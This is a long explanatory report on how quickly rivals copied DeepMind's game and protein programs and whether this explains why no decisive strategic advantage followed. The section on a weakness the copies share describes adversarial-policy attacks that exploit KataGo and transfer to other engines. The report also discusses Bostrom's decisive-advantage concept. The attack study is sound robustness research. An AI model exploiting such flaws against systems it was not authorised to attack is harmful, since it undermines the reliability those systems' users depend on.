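# How quickly rivals copy superhuman narrow AI systems, and whether copying explains the lack of a decisive edge

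## What counts as an exclusive lead, a copy and a decisive edge

Several AI programs have become far better than people, or than any earlier method, at a single task. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles in the board game Go. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero defeated leading chess and shogi (Japanese chess) programs that could already beat human champions. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments can measure them. None of these programs gave DeepMind, or its parent company Google, a commanding position in business, politics or war.

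A superhuman narrow AI system may have failed to give its owner a decisive edge because rivals caught up before the owner could use its lead to gain power. It may also be that skill at the system's task could not have given the owner much power, however long the owner had kept it exclusive. Both explanations may be true of the same system. Telling them apart requires clear definitions, because people use "lead", "copy" and "diffusion" to mean several different things.

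### Leads, copies and when the clock starts

A superhuman narrow system is a program that outperforms the best people, or the best earlier methods, at one bounded task. The definition includes earlier methods because some tasks, such as predicting protein structure, have no human champion. AlphaZero fits because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that plays chess cannot play Go. It is a slightly awkward fit, since DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing AI, credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

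An exclusive lead is the period in which only one actor can use a capability at a given level. The level matters because the owner may have improved its system by the time a rival reaches last year's standard. Replication means that an outsider builds a system that performs about as well as the original, by the same method or another. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses a stricter definition that requires an identical architecture, training from scratch and benchmark scores within 2% of the original's. That definition suits a study of how technical knowledge spreads, but the looser one is better for a question about power, because an owner's exclusive lead ends once a rival can do the same thing, however the rival's system works.

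Parity is equal performance on a stated test, and two programs at parity on one test may perform very differently on another. The replication lag is the time from the first public demonstration of a capability until a rival has a system that performs about as well.

Counting from a different date can change the result a great deal. Suppose a laboratory gets a program working in July 2030 but keeps it secret until a public demonstration in January 2031. It publishes a paper in October 2031 and releases the training code, without the trained program, in April 2032. A rival reaches parity in July 2032. The exclusive lead, counted from when the program first worked, is 24 months, and the replication lag, counted from the demonstration, is 18. Counting from the paper gives nine months, and counting from the code gives three. The 24-month figure measures how long the owner was the only one with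 a program that good. The three-month figure gives some indication of how hard the program is to train for a team that already has the instructions, but almost no information about the owner's opportunity.

In real cases, the length of a lead also depends on which event counts as its end. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, is not a narrow system, but the dates of its copying are unusually well documented. By Rethink Priorities' count, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, while the first successful replication of GPT-3, by Meta, took 23 months. OpenAI had also delayed its paper by an estimated four months, and including that delay would lengthen the two figures to 11 and 27 months. DeepMind then held back its paper on Gopher for an estimated nine months, so OpenAI's lead had ended some time before outsiders could know.

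Conversion time, the last of the time terms, is how long an owner needs to turn a capability into money, market position, or military or political power. It can be short. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that copying an idea takes time and effort even when its originator publishes everything, so the originator still gets a temporary monopoly. Even a brief monopoly may be enough to profit from, for instance by trading on the knowledge that a market-moving technology has just become feasible. Other conversions take years, such as designing a drug and getting it approved. Fast copying can explain a missing gain only where the rival caught up before the owner could have finished converting the capability.

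### Four things called diffusion

"Diffusion" is the usual word for the spread of a technology, and it covers at least four processes with different effects on a lead.

Outsiders can copy a system by rebuilding it, as several groups did with AlphaZero's method for Go. The owner then permanently loses its exclusivity. Rivals may instead absorb the idea into a program with a quite different design, as Stockfish's developers did when they added a neural network to their chess program. The resulting program can still outplay the original.

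Access is a separate case, in which other people use the owner's system, either through an online service or by downloading its weights, the trained numbers that determine what a neural network does. Access costs far less than rebuilding. In November 2022 Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that every publicly known model of GPT-3's kind had come from companies with more than $10 million in capital, or from partnerships that included one. Yet it thought that hundreds to thousands of people could run such a model themselves once weights were available. An owner can meter or cut off an online service, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

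Finally, use across the economy is different from copying by rivals. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the innovation that turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion comes later, when people take up the product and adapt what they do to suit it. Every rival may have a capability that hardly anyone uses, and millions of customers may rely on something only one firm can make, in which case wide use enriches that firm without ending its lead.

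### How AlphaZero learns

How easily outsiders can rebuild a system depends on what goes into it, and the game programs have few components. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned from no human games. The system consists of a neural network, a tree search, and self-play, which is training on games the program plays against itself.

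The network takes in a board position *s* and outputs a list of probabilities **p**, one for each possible move, and a number *v* that predicts the game's result. Before each move, a search makes 1,600 passes through the tree of possible continuations. On each pass it favors moves that have turned out well so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search uses the evaluation to update its averages for the moves that led there. By the end, the search has visited some moves far more often than others, and these visit counts give a new set of move probabilities, **π**, which is usually much better than **p**.

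The program plays both sides of a game in this way and records the final result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The squared term is the error in predicting the game's result. The middle term grows as the network's move probabilities diverge from those of the search. The last term, scaled by a small constant *c*, discourages extreme weights. The network therefore learns to predict the search's results directly, which gives the next search better starting guesses, and the cycle repeats. After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

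AlphaZero uses the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero, with the Go-specific parts removed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the changes. AlphaZero allows for draws and doesn't exploit the symmetry of the Go board. It also drops the rule that a new network had to win 55% of its games against the old one before replacing it. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo, a champion shogi program, after less than two.

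Those hours are a little misleading, because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. To copy the system, a rival needed the rules of the game, the published method and a great deal of computing power. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), who describe Facebook's rebuild in *ELF OpenGo*, judged that most researchers could not get that much computing power.

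### How the tests score them

Game programs get their scores on the Elo scale, on which only differences between ratings mean anything. If player A has rating *R*_A and player B has *R*_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

In DeepMind's internal tournament, the final AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185, and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, had a rating of 4,858. The 327-point gap gives an exponent of −0.82 and an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.15), or about 0.87. The two programs then played 100 games at a slower pace, and AlphaGo Zero won 89.

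The AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol had a rating of 3,739 in the same tournament. A rival that matched it in late 2017 would have ended DeepMind's exclusive lead at that level, but would still have been more than 1,400 points behind DeepMind's best system.

The gap was much smaller in chess. AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo. Silver and colleagues noted that frequent draws compress Elo differences in top-level chess, so this figure may understate the difference in skill. They also found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so anyone claiming parity between two such programs should state the time limit and hardware.

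Developers often track training by playing each new version of a program against the previous one. Tian and colleagues showed that Elo ratings computed this way are inflated, because a new version gains rating by beating its immediate predecessor even if it has become worse against older versions. These ratings are therefore not a sound basis for comparing programs from different laboratories.

Protein structure prediction needs a different test. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A structure predictor takes the amino acid sequence, usually with an alignment of related sequences from other organisms, and outputs three-dimensional coordinates for the atoms and an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is.

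Every two years CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, tests these programs in a blind contest. Experimenters supply proteins whose structures they have worked out but not yet made public, entrants submit predictions, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the real structures. The main score for single proteins, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one, find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), and average the four percentages. For example, percentages of 60, 80, 95 and 100 give a score of 83.75.

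According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' report on the 2024 round, AlphaFold 2 pushed the median best score above 90 in 2020. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and then hardly at all, probably because the predictions were already as close to the experimental results as experimental error allows. In 2024 a group called Yang-Server scored a little higher than AlphaFold 3.

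This is parity on the stated test, but when everyone scores near the maximum, the test can no longer separate the best program from a merely excellent one. Entrants still have room to improve on complexes of several proteins, where they did worst on antibodies bound to their targets. Most of the successful groups in 2024, including Yang-Server, also used some version of AlphaFold inside their own method. They caught up largely because they had access to AlphaFold and could build it into their work, so their scores are weak evidence of how hard it was to rebuild.

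### What would count as decisive

The strongest outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to permit complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly, as having an effective response to every move an opponent could make. Under both definitions, the advantage is relative to what everyone else has, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today (EA Forum encyclopedia entry, 2020).

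A decisive edge depends on who controls an AI as well as on what it can do. Katja Grace (2014) observed in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, that all the copies of an AI program might together outdo the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties controlled different copies.

No technology has yet given anyone world domination, so we learn little from a Go program's failure to do so. Lesser outcomes are better tests, and profit is the easiest of them to achieve. An owner can profit from an idea that anyone is free to copy if the owner also has something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach its own difficult ore deposits. Market dominance is harder because the owner has to keep most of a market's customers for years while rivals try to win them away.

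Military advantage also comes in degrees. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of the case for racing to build superintelligent AI, examines the claim that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage over states without such a system. To be decisive against a nuclear power, the technology would have to undermine that country's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation, which is a very high bar. If AI spread gradually from one economy to another, as Industrial Revolution technologies did, the leading state might not gain a decisive advantage.

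## Rebuilding AlphaZero from its published method: Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

Three groups rebuilt DeepMind's Go program in public and documented the work well enough for others to establish when it was done and what it cost. Each started from the AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017, without DeepMind's program to study. Writing the software was easier than training it, which took from about two weeks to more than two years, depending on the group's computing power.

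### What DeepMind published and what it kept

The paper contained almost everything outsiders needed to write the program. Silver and colleagues described the training loop and the layers of the network, and reported that each training batch held 2,048 positions drawn from a pool of 500,000 recent games. They also explained how much random noise the search adds so that it tries unlikely moves, and when the program should resign.

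DeepMind withheld its code, its trained weights and nearly all of the 29 million games from its longest training run. The paper also left out some details. When Tian and colleagues at Facebook compared DeepMind's settings with their own, they found no value for *c*_puct, the constant that sets how strongly the search favors moves it has seldom tried. They also found no value for the virtual loss, a temporary penalty that keeps parallel search threads from all following the same line of play. DeepMind had not said how many machines generated the self-play games, either.

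Outsiders could choose values for the two constants by experiment. Facebook tried several values of each and settled on 1.5 for *c*_puct and 1 for the virtual loss. A bad value could make the program much weaker. With a virtual loss of 0.1, it won only 22% of its games against the same program with a virtual loss of 1. The missing machine count was a more serious problem, because without it outsiders could not tell what the project had cost.

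DeepMind supplied some of this later. Its first AlphaZero paper, in December 2017, gave the number of chips. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) added pseudocode, but Facebook had released a superhuman Go program for free seven months earlier.

### Leela Zero: a training run on volunteers' graphics cards

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, in *Zero performance* (2017), a mailing-list thread that he began on 20 October, announced that he had already reconstructed the full network. Pascutto, the author of an earlier Go program called Leela, had timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end gaming card. One self-play move took 9.3 seconds, compared with DeepMind's 0.4. Guessing at 200 moves per game, he worked out how long DeepMind's 29 million games would take him:

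29,000,000 × 200 × 9.3 seconds ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 1,700 years

Almost all of that time would go to playing games. The same card could train one new version of the network in four and a half hours, but would need eight and a half days to play the 400 test games DeepMind used to judge each version. Another member of the list passed on a report that DeepMind had used thousands of tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. Pascutto thought this would explain a cost of $25 million, a figure he attributed to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

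People on the list soon found ways to reduce the computation. A network with half the layers and half the channels per layer needs about an eighth as much, and searching 400 positions per move instead of 1,600 cuts that by another factor of four. Together these changes would reduce the 1,700 years to about 53, or roughly six months for a hundred volunteers with similar cards. Pascutto also noted that games from a small network could later train a bigger one.

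Within days he released Leela Zero, a free program built to the paper's design, and the project produced its first network in November 2017. Leela Zero's documentation describes one small correction to the original, an extra input that removes a slight advantage Black had in detecting the edge of the board. Otherwise it was "an open source AlphaGo Zero" without the weights, which volunteers had to help produce.

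Volunteers installed a small program that connected to a central server, played Leela Zero against itself on their graphics cards, and uploaded each finished game. The project trained each new network on the most recent games. When a new network beat the current best one in a test match, the project used it to generate the games that followed.

This arrangement produced games slowly. At one early point, according to a forum thread titled *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released*, 288 clients were producing about 57,000 games a day. At that rate, the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would take 86 days, and the 29 million of its 40-day run almost 17 months. The network was also still small, and each increase in its size meant that every game took more computation. The project could not have saved time by stockpiling games in advance, because the network improves by learning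 from its own latest play. Wu (2020) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that bugs also slowed learning for the first 10–15% of the run.

Leela Zero needed more than a year to reach the top level, even though it trained at various points on games from Facebook's stronger networks, which by Wu's account probably sped it up. Its last networks were much stronger than Facebook's. In December 2019 Pascutto told contributors that the first run was nearly over "after just over 2 years" (reposted in Sigaty, 2019, *End of Leela Zero Development January 31 2020*). The volunteers had played 500,000 games without finding a better network, and Pascutto lacked the time and energy for a second run. The project closed in February 2021.

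### ELF OpenGo: the same method with 2,000 GPUs

Facebook's AI laboratory, which had the hardware the volunteers lacked, began work in early 2018. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced the release of both the code and a trained model on 2 May, less than seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper.

Facebook's main engineering problem was that it had graphics processors (GPUs) rather than the TPUs DeepMind used. A GPU is efficient only when it evaluates many positions at once, and a single game doesn't produce enough of them. Tian and colleagues therefore ran 32 self-play workers on each GPU and pooled the positions that needed evaluating. Each GPU then produced about one move per second, compared with 2.5 for a single AlphaGo Zero worker.

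Facebook's team also gained a lot from DeepMind's second paper. AlphaZero had no test matches between networks, so its machines could continue their games with the latest weights, while AlphaGo Zero's had to abandon their games and start again. Switching to AlphaZero's scheme raised Facebook's output of games more than fivefold. When the team trained small networks for 12 hours under each scheme, the one trained with AlphaZero's beat the other 100 games to 0.

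To show that ELF OpenGo was superhuman, Facebook hired four professionals ranked between third and 30th in the world, Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan. Each played five games and was offered a large bonus for beating the program. ELF OpenGo ran on a single GPU with 50 seconds per move and did not compute during its opponent's turns, while the humans had unlimited time. One game lasted more than six hours. The program had won all 14 games played by the day of its release, according to Slashdot's *Facebook's Open-Source Go Bot Can Now Beat Professional Players*, and it finished 20–0. It also beat Leela Zero's network of late April 2018 by 980 games to 18, a gap of about 700 Elo.

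Nobody, including Facebook, can reproduce the model that won those games, because the team kept changing the code while it trained. Tian and colleagues called it a prototype and trained a second model from scratch under fixed conditions, which was about 150 Elo stronger. Facebook announced the new model's release in February 2019 in *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights*. The accompanying data set held 20 million self-play games, so outsiders now had equivalents of everything DeepMind had kept back.

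Other developers quickly used these releases. Soon after the first one, a volunteer converted Facebook's weights to run in Leela Zero's engine, according to the forum thread *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*. The project scheduled a match but had to cancel it because the conversion was faulty. Before long, though, the two programs could run each other's networks.

Replication took about 26 months, counting from AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 to ELF OpenGo. For the first 19 of those months, outsiders had only DeepMind's older paper, which described a more complicated system that learned partly from human games.

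DeepMind's lead may have ended earlier than this, because several companies were building strong Go programs in private. Tian and colleagues list Fine Art, from the Chinese company Tencent, along with Golaxy, DeepZen and others. Tencent also released an open program, PhoenixGo, which played at about Leela Zero's level. Golaxy appeared to predict final scores, but Wu knew of no published account of its methods and had to develop that ability independently. Without training records or dated matches against DeepMind's programs, nobody can say when the private programs caught up. The 26 months are therefore an upper limit on DeepMind's exclusive lead at the level that beat Lee Sedol.

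### KataGo: getting more from each game

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo by keeping AlphaZero's basic loop and looking for waste in it. Like the others, KataGo started from random play. It overtook ELF OpenGo after 4.2 million games, which took 19 days on about 27 GPUs. Wu then ran three 400-game matches between the two programs under different time and search settings, and KataGo won 239, 246 and 254 games.

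One of KataGo's main changes, which Wu called playout cap randomization, was to vary the number of playouts between moves. A playout is one pass of the search, and AlphaZero uses about the same number for every move. This is a poor compromise because the network learns two things with different requirements. Learning to predict the winner takes many games, since each game yields only one result. Learning to predict good moves takes deep searches, since a shallow search mostly repeats the network's first guess. KataGo searched 600 positions on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the fully searched moves. This averages 225 positions per move, so the same computing power produces more than twice as many games as a full search on every move would.

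Policy target pruning deals with the noise that makes the search try unlikely moves. A good but surprising move may look bad at first glance, in which case the search drops it. KataGo guarantees each move that the search has tried at least

*n* = √(2 · *P* · *N*)

playouts, where *P* is the probability the network gives the move after adding noise and *N* is the number of playouts so far. A move with a 2% probability gets about five playouts out of 600. Most such moves really are bad, and in AlphaZero the network would learn to imitate the wasted visits. KataGo subtracts them before training unless the search has found that the move was good.

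Global pooling changes the network so that every point receives information from the whole board. The ordinary layers combine information only from neighboring points, so information from one corner takes many layers to reach another. At several stages, KataGo also computes the average and maximum of each feature over the whole board and feeds the results back to every point. Whole-board information is needed in ko fights, because a player may not retake a stone at once and must first make a threat somewhere else.

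The ownership and score targets provide more detailed feedback. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, AlphaZero's value target records only the loss, and the network needs many games to link that loss to the corner. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point at the end and the winning margin, so its ownership errors are concentrated in that corner.

To measure what each change contributed, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days, each missing one component. The last column of the table gives the training time each version needed to reach the same strength as the full program, divided by the time the full program needed.

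| Component removed | Elo after about two days | Training time, relative to full KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Playout cap randomization | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 |

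Multiplied together, the factors come to about 9.1. The four general techniques contribute a factor of 3.6, and the two that depend on knowledge of Go contribute a factor of 2.6. Wu suspects that the total is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. No single technique explains KataGo's efficiency, and one person with a modest cluster found most of the efficiency gains within about two years of DeepMind's paper.

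### What the training runs cost

Wu puts AlphaZero's Go training at about 41 TPU-years, ELF OpenGo's at 74 GPU-years and KataGo's at 1.4. Each figure is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run:

| Run | Chips generating games | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Wu's figure | 5,000 TPUs | about 3 days | 41 TPU-years |
| AlphaZero, full run | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 178 TPU-years |
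| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | about 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

ELF OpenGo used about 50 times as much GPU time as KataGo, and the comparison is sound because both used the same model of GPU. Wu also counted network evaluations, weighted by network size, and again got a factor of about 50. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for a V100, Facebook's run would cost about $1.3 million and Wu's about $25,000.

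The figure for AlphaZero is much less certain. Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that the Go run lasted 13 days, which gives 178 TPU-years, more than four times Wu's number. They also reported that AlphaZero took 30 hours, or about 17 TPU-years, to pass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The right figure depends on which level of play the copy is meant to match.

There is also no reliable way to convert TPU-years into GPU-years. DeepMind considered its first-generation TPU roughly as fast at running a trained network as a Titan V, a close relative of the V100, but warned that the designs were not directly comparable. Tian and colleagues estimated that each of their GPUs did about half the work of one of AlphaGo Zero's TPU workers. They also cited an image-recognition benchmark in which one TPU matched eight V100s. If one TPU equals anywhere from one to eight GPUs, 41 TPU-years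 could equal between 41 and about 330 GPU-years. KataGo certainly took far less computation to train than AlphaZero, but these estimates vary too much to support a precise multiple.

Since then, reaching the old standard has come to require less computing, while training the best programs has come to require more. Volunteers have continued KataGo's training from where its previous official run ended in June 2020. By 2023, training its strongest networks had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days, nearly 30 times as much computing as the 19-day run. In April 2026 KataGo's developers added a strong, large network from outside contributors, and by September they were training transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

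The best recent evidence on how much computing power it takes to start from scratch comes from chess. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style program in two and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. That is 480 GPU-hours, whereas AlphaZero's nine-hour chess run used about 45,000 TPU-hours. The program reached a rating of about 3,250 when it searched 100,000 times per move, which took an estimated five seconds or less.

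Braun has not shown that his program matches AlphaZero, however. Its rating comes from games against Stockfish 13 with limited search, and the strongest opponent could examine only 200,000 positions per move. The Stockfish that AlphaZero defeated examined 60 million positions a second. Braun's run does show that one person can now train a very strong chess program over a long weekend, on hardware that a small laboratory could afford.

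### Judging parity with a program nobody could play

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so no outsider could settle the question of parity with a match. Developers relied on indirect evidence instead.

Games against professionals can show that a program is superhuman, but not by how much. A program that wins 86% of its games against an opponent, a lead of about 320 Elo, has only a 5% chance of winning 20 in a row. ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record therefore indicates that it is well above the best humans. The record doesn't show how it compares with DeepMind's programs, because both the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and the far stronger AlphaGo Zero might also have gone 20–0.

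Matches between the copies rank them more finely, but only against each other. According to KataGo's documentation, the network from the 19-day run is slightly stronger than Facebook's final model, and about as strong as roughly the 200th Leela Zero network when both search the same number of positions.

The remaining evidence is how closely the copies followed DeepMind's method. Tian and colleagues at Facebook called their model "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size, and the training details support that claim. Facebook used nearly the same algorithm and trained on about 3.1 billion positions, compared with about 2.9 billion for AlphaZero. DeepMind had also found that repeated runs of its algorithm reached similar strengths, so a faithful rerun elsewhere should have reached a similar strength too.

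This is good evidence that the rebuilt systems had matched AlphaGo Zero's smaller, three-day network by 2018 or early 2019. The evidence is weaker for the larger network that DeepMind trained for 40 days. KataGo's later networks have probably passed that one too, because they have had much more training than the version that beat ELF OpenGo, but no one has been able to test this.

### A weakness that the copies share

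Programs built by the same method also tend to have the same weaknesses. One example is the ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board and that beginners learn to read early. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in training, and Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them. Wu worked around this by giving KataGo's network information about ladders as an input.

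In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a much worse flaw. They trained a program, starting from random play, solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, and let it query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. After the team blocked that trick, a second attacker learned to make KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captured it all. The network's estimate of KataGo's chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

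This second attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, more than KataGo needs to outplay any human. Even when searching ten million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Its training used about 14% of the computing power that had gone into the KataGo network it defeated, but over four times as much as Wu's original run.

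Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to human amateurs, so it should never beat either program. People were far better at transferring the trick to other opponents. One of the paper's authors, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no computer assistance. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Tencent's private Fine Art.

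KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning against the new networks, even when they searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a variation of the same attack to win 47% of its games against an updated KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

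The success against Fine Art suggests that secrecy may not preserve a lead, because an opponent can find a flaw in an open copy and try it on a closed program that learned in much the same way. Nobody has publicly tested DeepMind's original AlphaZero like this, but Wang and colleagues describe a similar attack by another team on a private replica. The attack won 90% of its games when the replica played without search, and 65% when the replica searched 800 positions per move.

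## How Stockfish adopted neural evaluation

The Go projects caught up with DeepMind by rebuilding its program. In chess, one group of volunteers did the same, while another kept improving Stockfish, the conventional program that AlphaZero had beaten. Stockfish now leads computer chess. It still uses conventional search, but it evaluates positions with a small neural network whose design came from Japanese shogi programming.

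### The 2017 match and the objections to it

Volunteers develop Stockfish in the open, and anyone may download it. In 2017 it evaluated a position with a weighted sum,

*v* = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + *w*₃φ₃ + …

where each φ measured something that experts considered important, such as material, pawn structure or king safety, and each *w* was a tuned weight. The sum takes very little time to compute. Stockfish combined it with alpha-beta search, which looks ahead move by move and skips any branch that is provably worse than one it has already found. Silver and colleagues measured Stockfish at 70 million positions a second, against 80,000 for AlphaZero. AlphaZero made up the difference by using its network to concentrate on the most promising moves.

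The two programs played 100 games at one minute per move. Stockfish ran 64 search threads with one gigabyte of hash memory, which stores the results of positions the engine has already examined. AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought these conditions had weakened his program. In *AlphaZero Chess*, he told the chess journalist Peter Doggers that Stockfish normally spends extra time on critical moves, which a fixed minute per move prevents. He added that the version was a year old, ran more threads than the developers had ever properly tested, and had far too little hash memory for that many threads. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also thought DeepMind could have made AlphaZero stronger with more work, and he called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans" because the programs differed so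 much in method and hardware.

The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" in Chess.com's report, *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*. His main complaint was that Stockfish had no opening book, a library of prepared first moves, but he didn't think a book would have changed the winner.

DeepMind reran the match for its 2018 paper under conditions that met most of these complaints. According to the news site ChessBase, Stockfish had 44 threads on 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of hash memory and a database of solved endgames. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. DeepMind also tested the newer Stockfish 9, let Stockfish use an opening book in some games, and gave AlphaZero only a third or a tenth of Stockfish's time in others. AlphaZero won the main match again, so the complaints cast doubt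 on the size of its 2017 lead, about 100 Elo, but not on whether it was ahead.

According to ChessBase, a $1,200 graphics card could do about as much work as one of AlphaZero's four TPUs. A keen amateur could therefore have afforded the hardware to run a program at AlphaZero's level, but not to train one.

### Leela Chess Zero

Romstad had suggested that a large distributed network of volunteers' computers might manage the training. Gary Linscott, another Stockfish author, soon began organizing one. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page, he adapted Leela Zero, the volunteer rebuild of AlphaGo Zero, to chess, and volunteers' computers played the training games, as they had for Leela Zero.

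Leela played its first tournament in April 2018, in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where engines play in divisions and the best two meet in a 100-game superfinal. That August it won the fourth division. The following season it climbed through three divisions to the superfinal, which it lost to Stockfish 49½–50½ in February 2019. It won the next superfinal 53½–46½ in May 2019, with 14 wins, 79 draws and 7 losses.

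That was 17 months after DeepMind announced AlphaZero's victory, and Leela had beaten a stronger Stockfish than AlphaZero faced. The comparison depends partly on hardware, since Leela runs on graphics processors and Stockfish on CPUs, and there is no obviously fair way to match the two. Still, an open program built on AlphaZero's method could now beat the best conventional engine over 100 games.

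Before it adopted neural evaluation, Stockfish could not reliably beat neural engines. It regained the Top Chess Engine Championship title in October 2019 by beating AllieStein, a neural engine. Leela, another neural engine, took the title back in April 2020, beating Stockfish 52½–47½, and also beat it 106–94 in Chess.com's championship that year. Stockfish regained the title from Leela in July 2020, winning 53½–46½.

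Stockfish played all of these matches with its handcrafted evaluation. According to the release notes for Stockfish 11, from January 2020, it was 150 Elo stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero, after many small changes to its evaluation and search. That gain is larger than AlphaZero's winning margin of about 100 Elo, but the two figures come from different opponents and conditions, so they aren't directly comparable. Stockfish's even record against Leela is better evidence that conventional development had closed most, and perhaps all, of the gap before Stockfish had any neural network.

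### How an efficiently updatable network works

In 2020, Stockfish adopted an NNUE, an efficiently updatable neural network (the initials are reversed). Yu Nasu proposed the design in *EUNN* (2018) for a program about to enter that year's World Computer Shogi Championship.

Most of the top shogi programs of the time gave a learned weight to each arrangement of three pieces and added up the weights of the arrangements on the board. This was fast because a move affected only the arrangements that included the moved piece. But a plain sum cannot directly represent an arrangement being valuable in one situation and useless in another, as a neural network can. Other shogi programmers had tried convolutional networks, the type DeepMind used, but these needed graphics processors and had to evaluate positions in batches. Nasu wrote that by March 2018 only AlphaZero had reached the top level with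 such a network, and it used special hardware.

Nasu designed a network that an ordinary processor could run on one position at a time. Its input is a long list of features that are either on or off. Each feature combines the square of a player's own king with the type, color and square of one other piece. An example is "White's king is on e1 and a white knight is on g1". In chess there are 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece and 64 squares for that piece, which makes

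64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 features.

Stockfish keeps two lists of inputs for the network, one based on each king's position. At most 30 inputs in each list are on at once, because a game begins with 30 pieces besides the kings.

Every feature has 256 weights, one for each unit in the first hidden layer. To find the hidden sums for one list, the program adds the weights of the features that are on, plus a constant for each unit, without any multiplication. It then limits each sum to the range from 0 to 1, which allows the value of one piece to depend on where the others stand. It joins the two sets of 256 numbers, starting with the set for the player whose turn it is, and passes them through two layers of 32 units to get a single score.

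When a piece moves, the program doesn't add everything up again. It corrects the sums it already has:

new hidden sum = old hidden sum − weights of removed features + weights of added features

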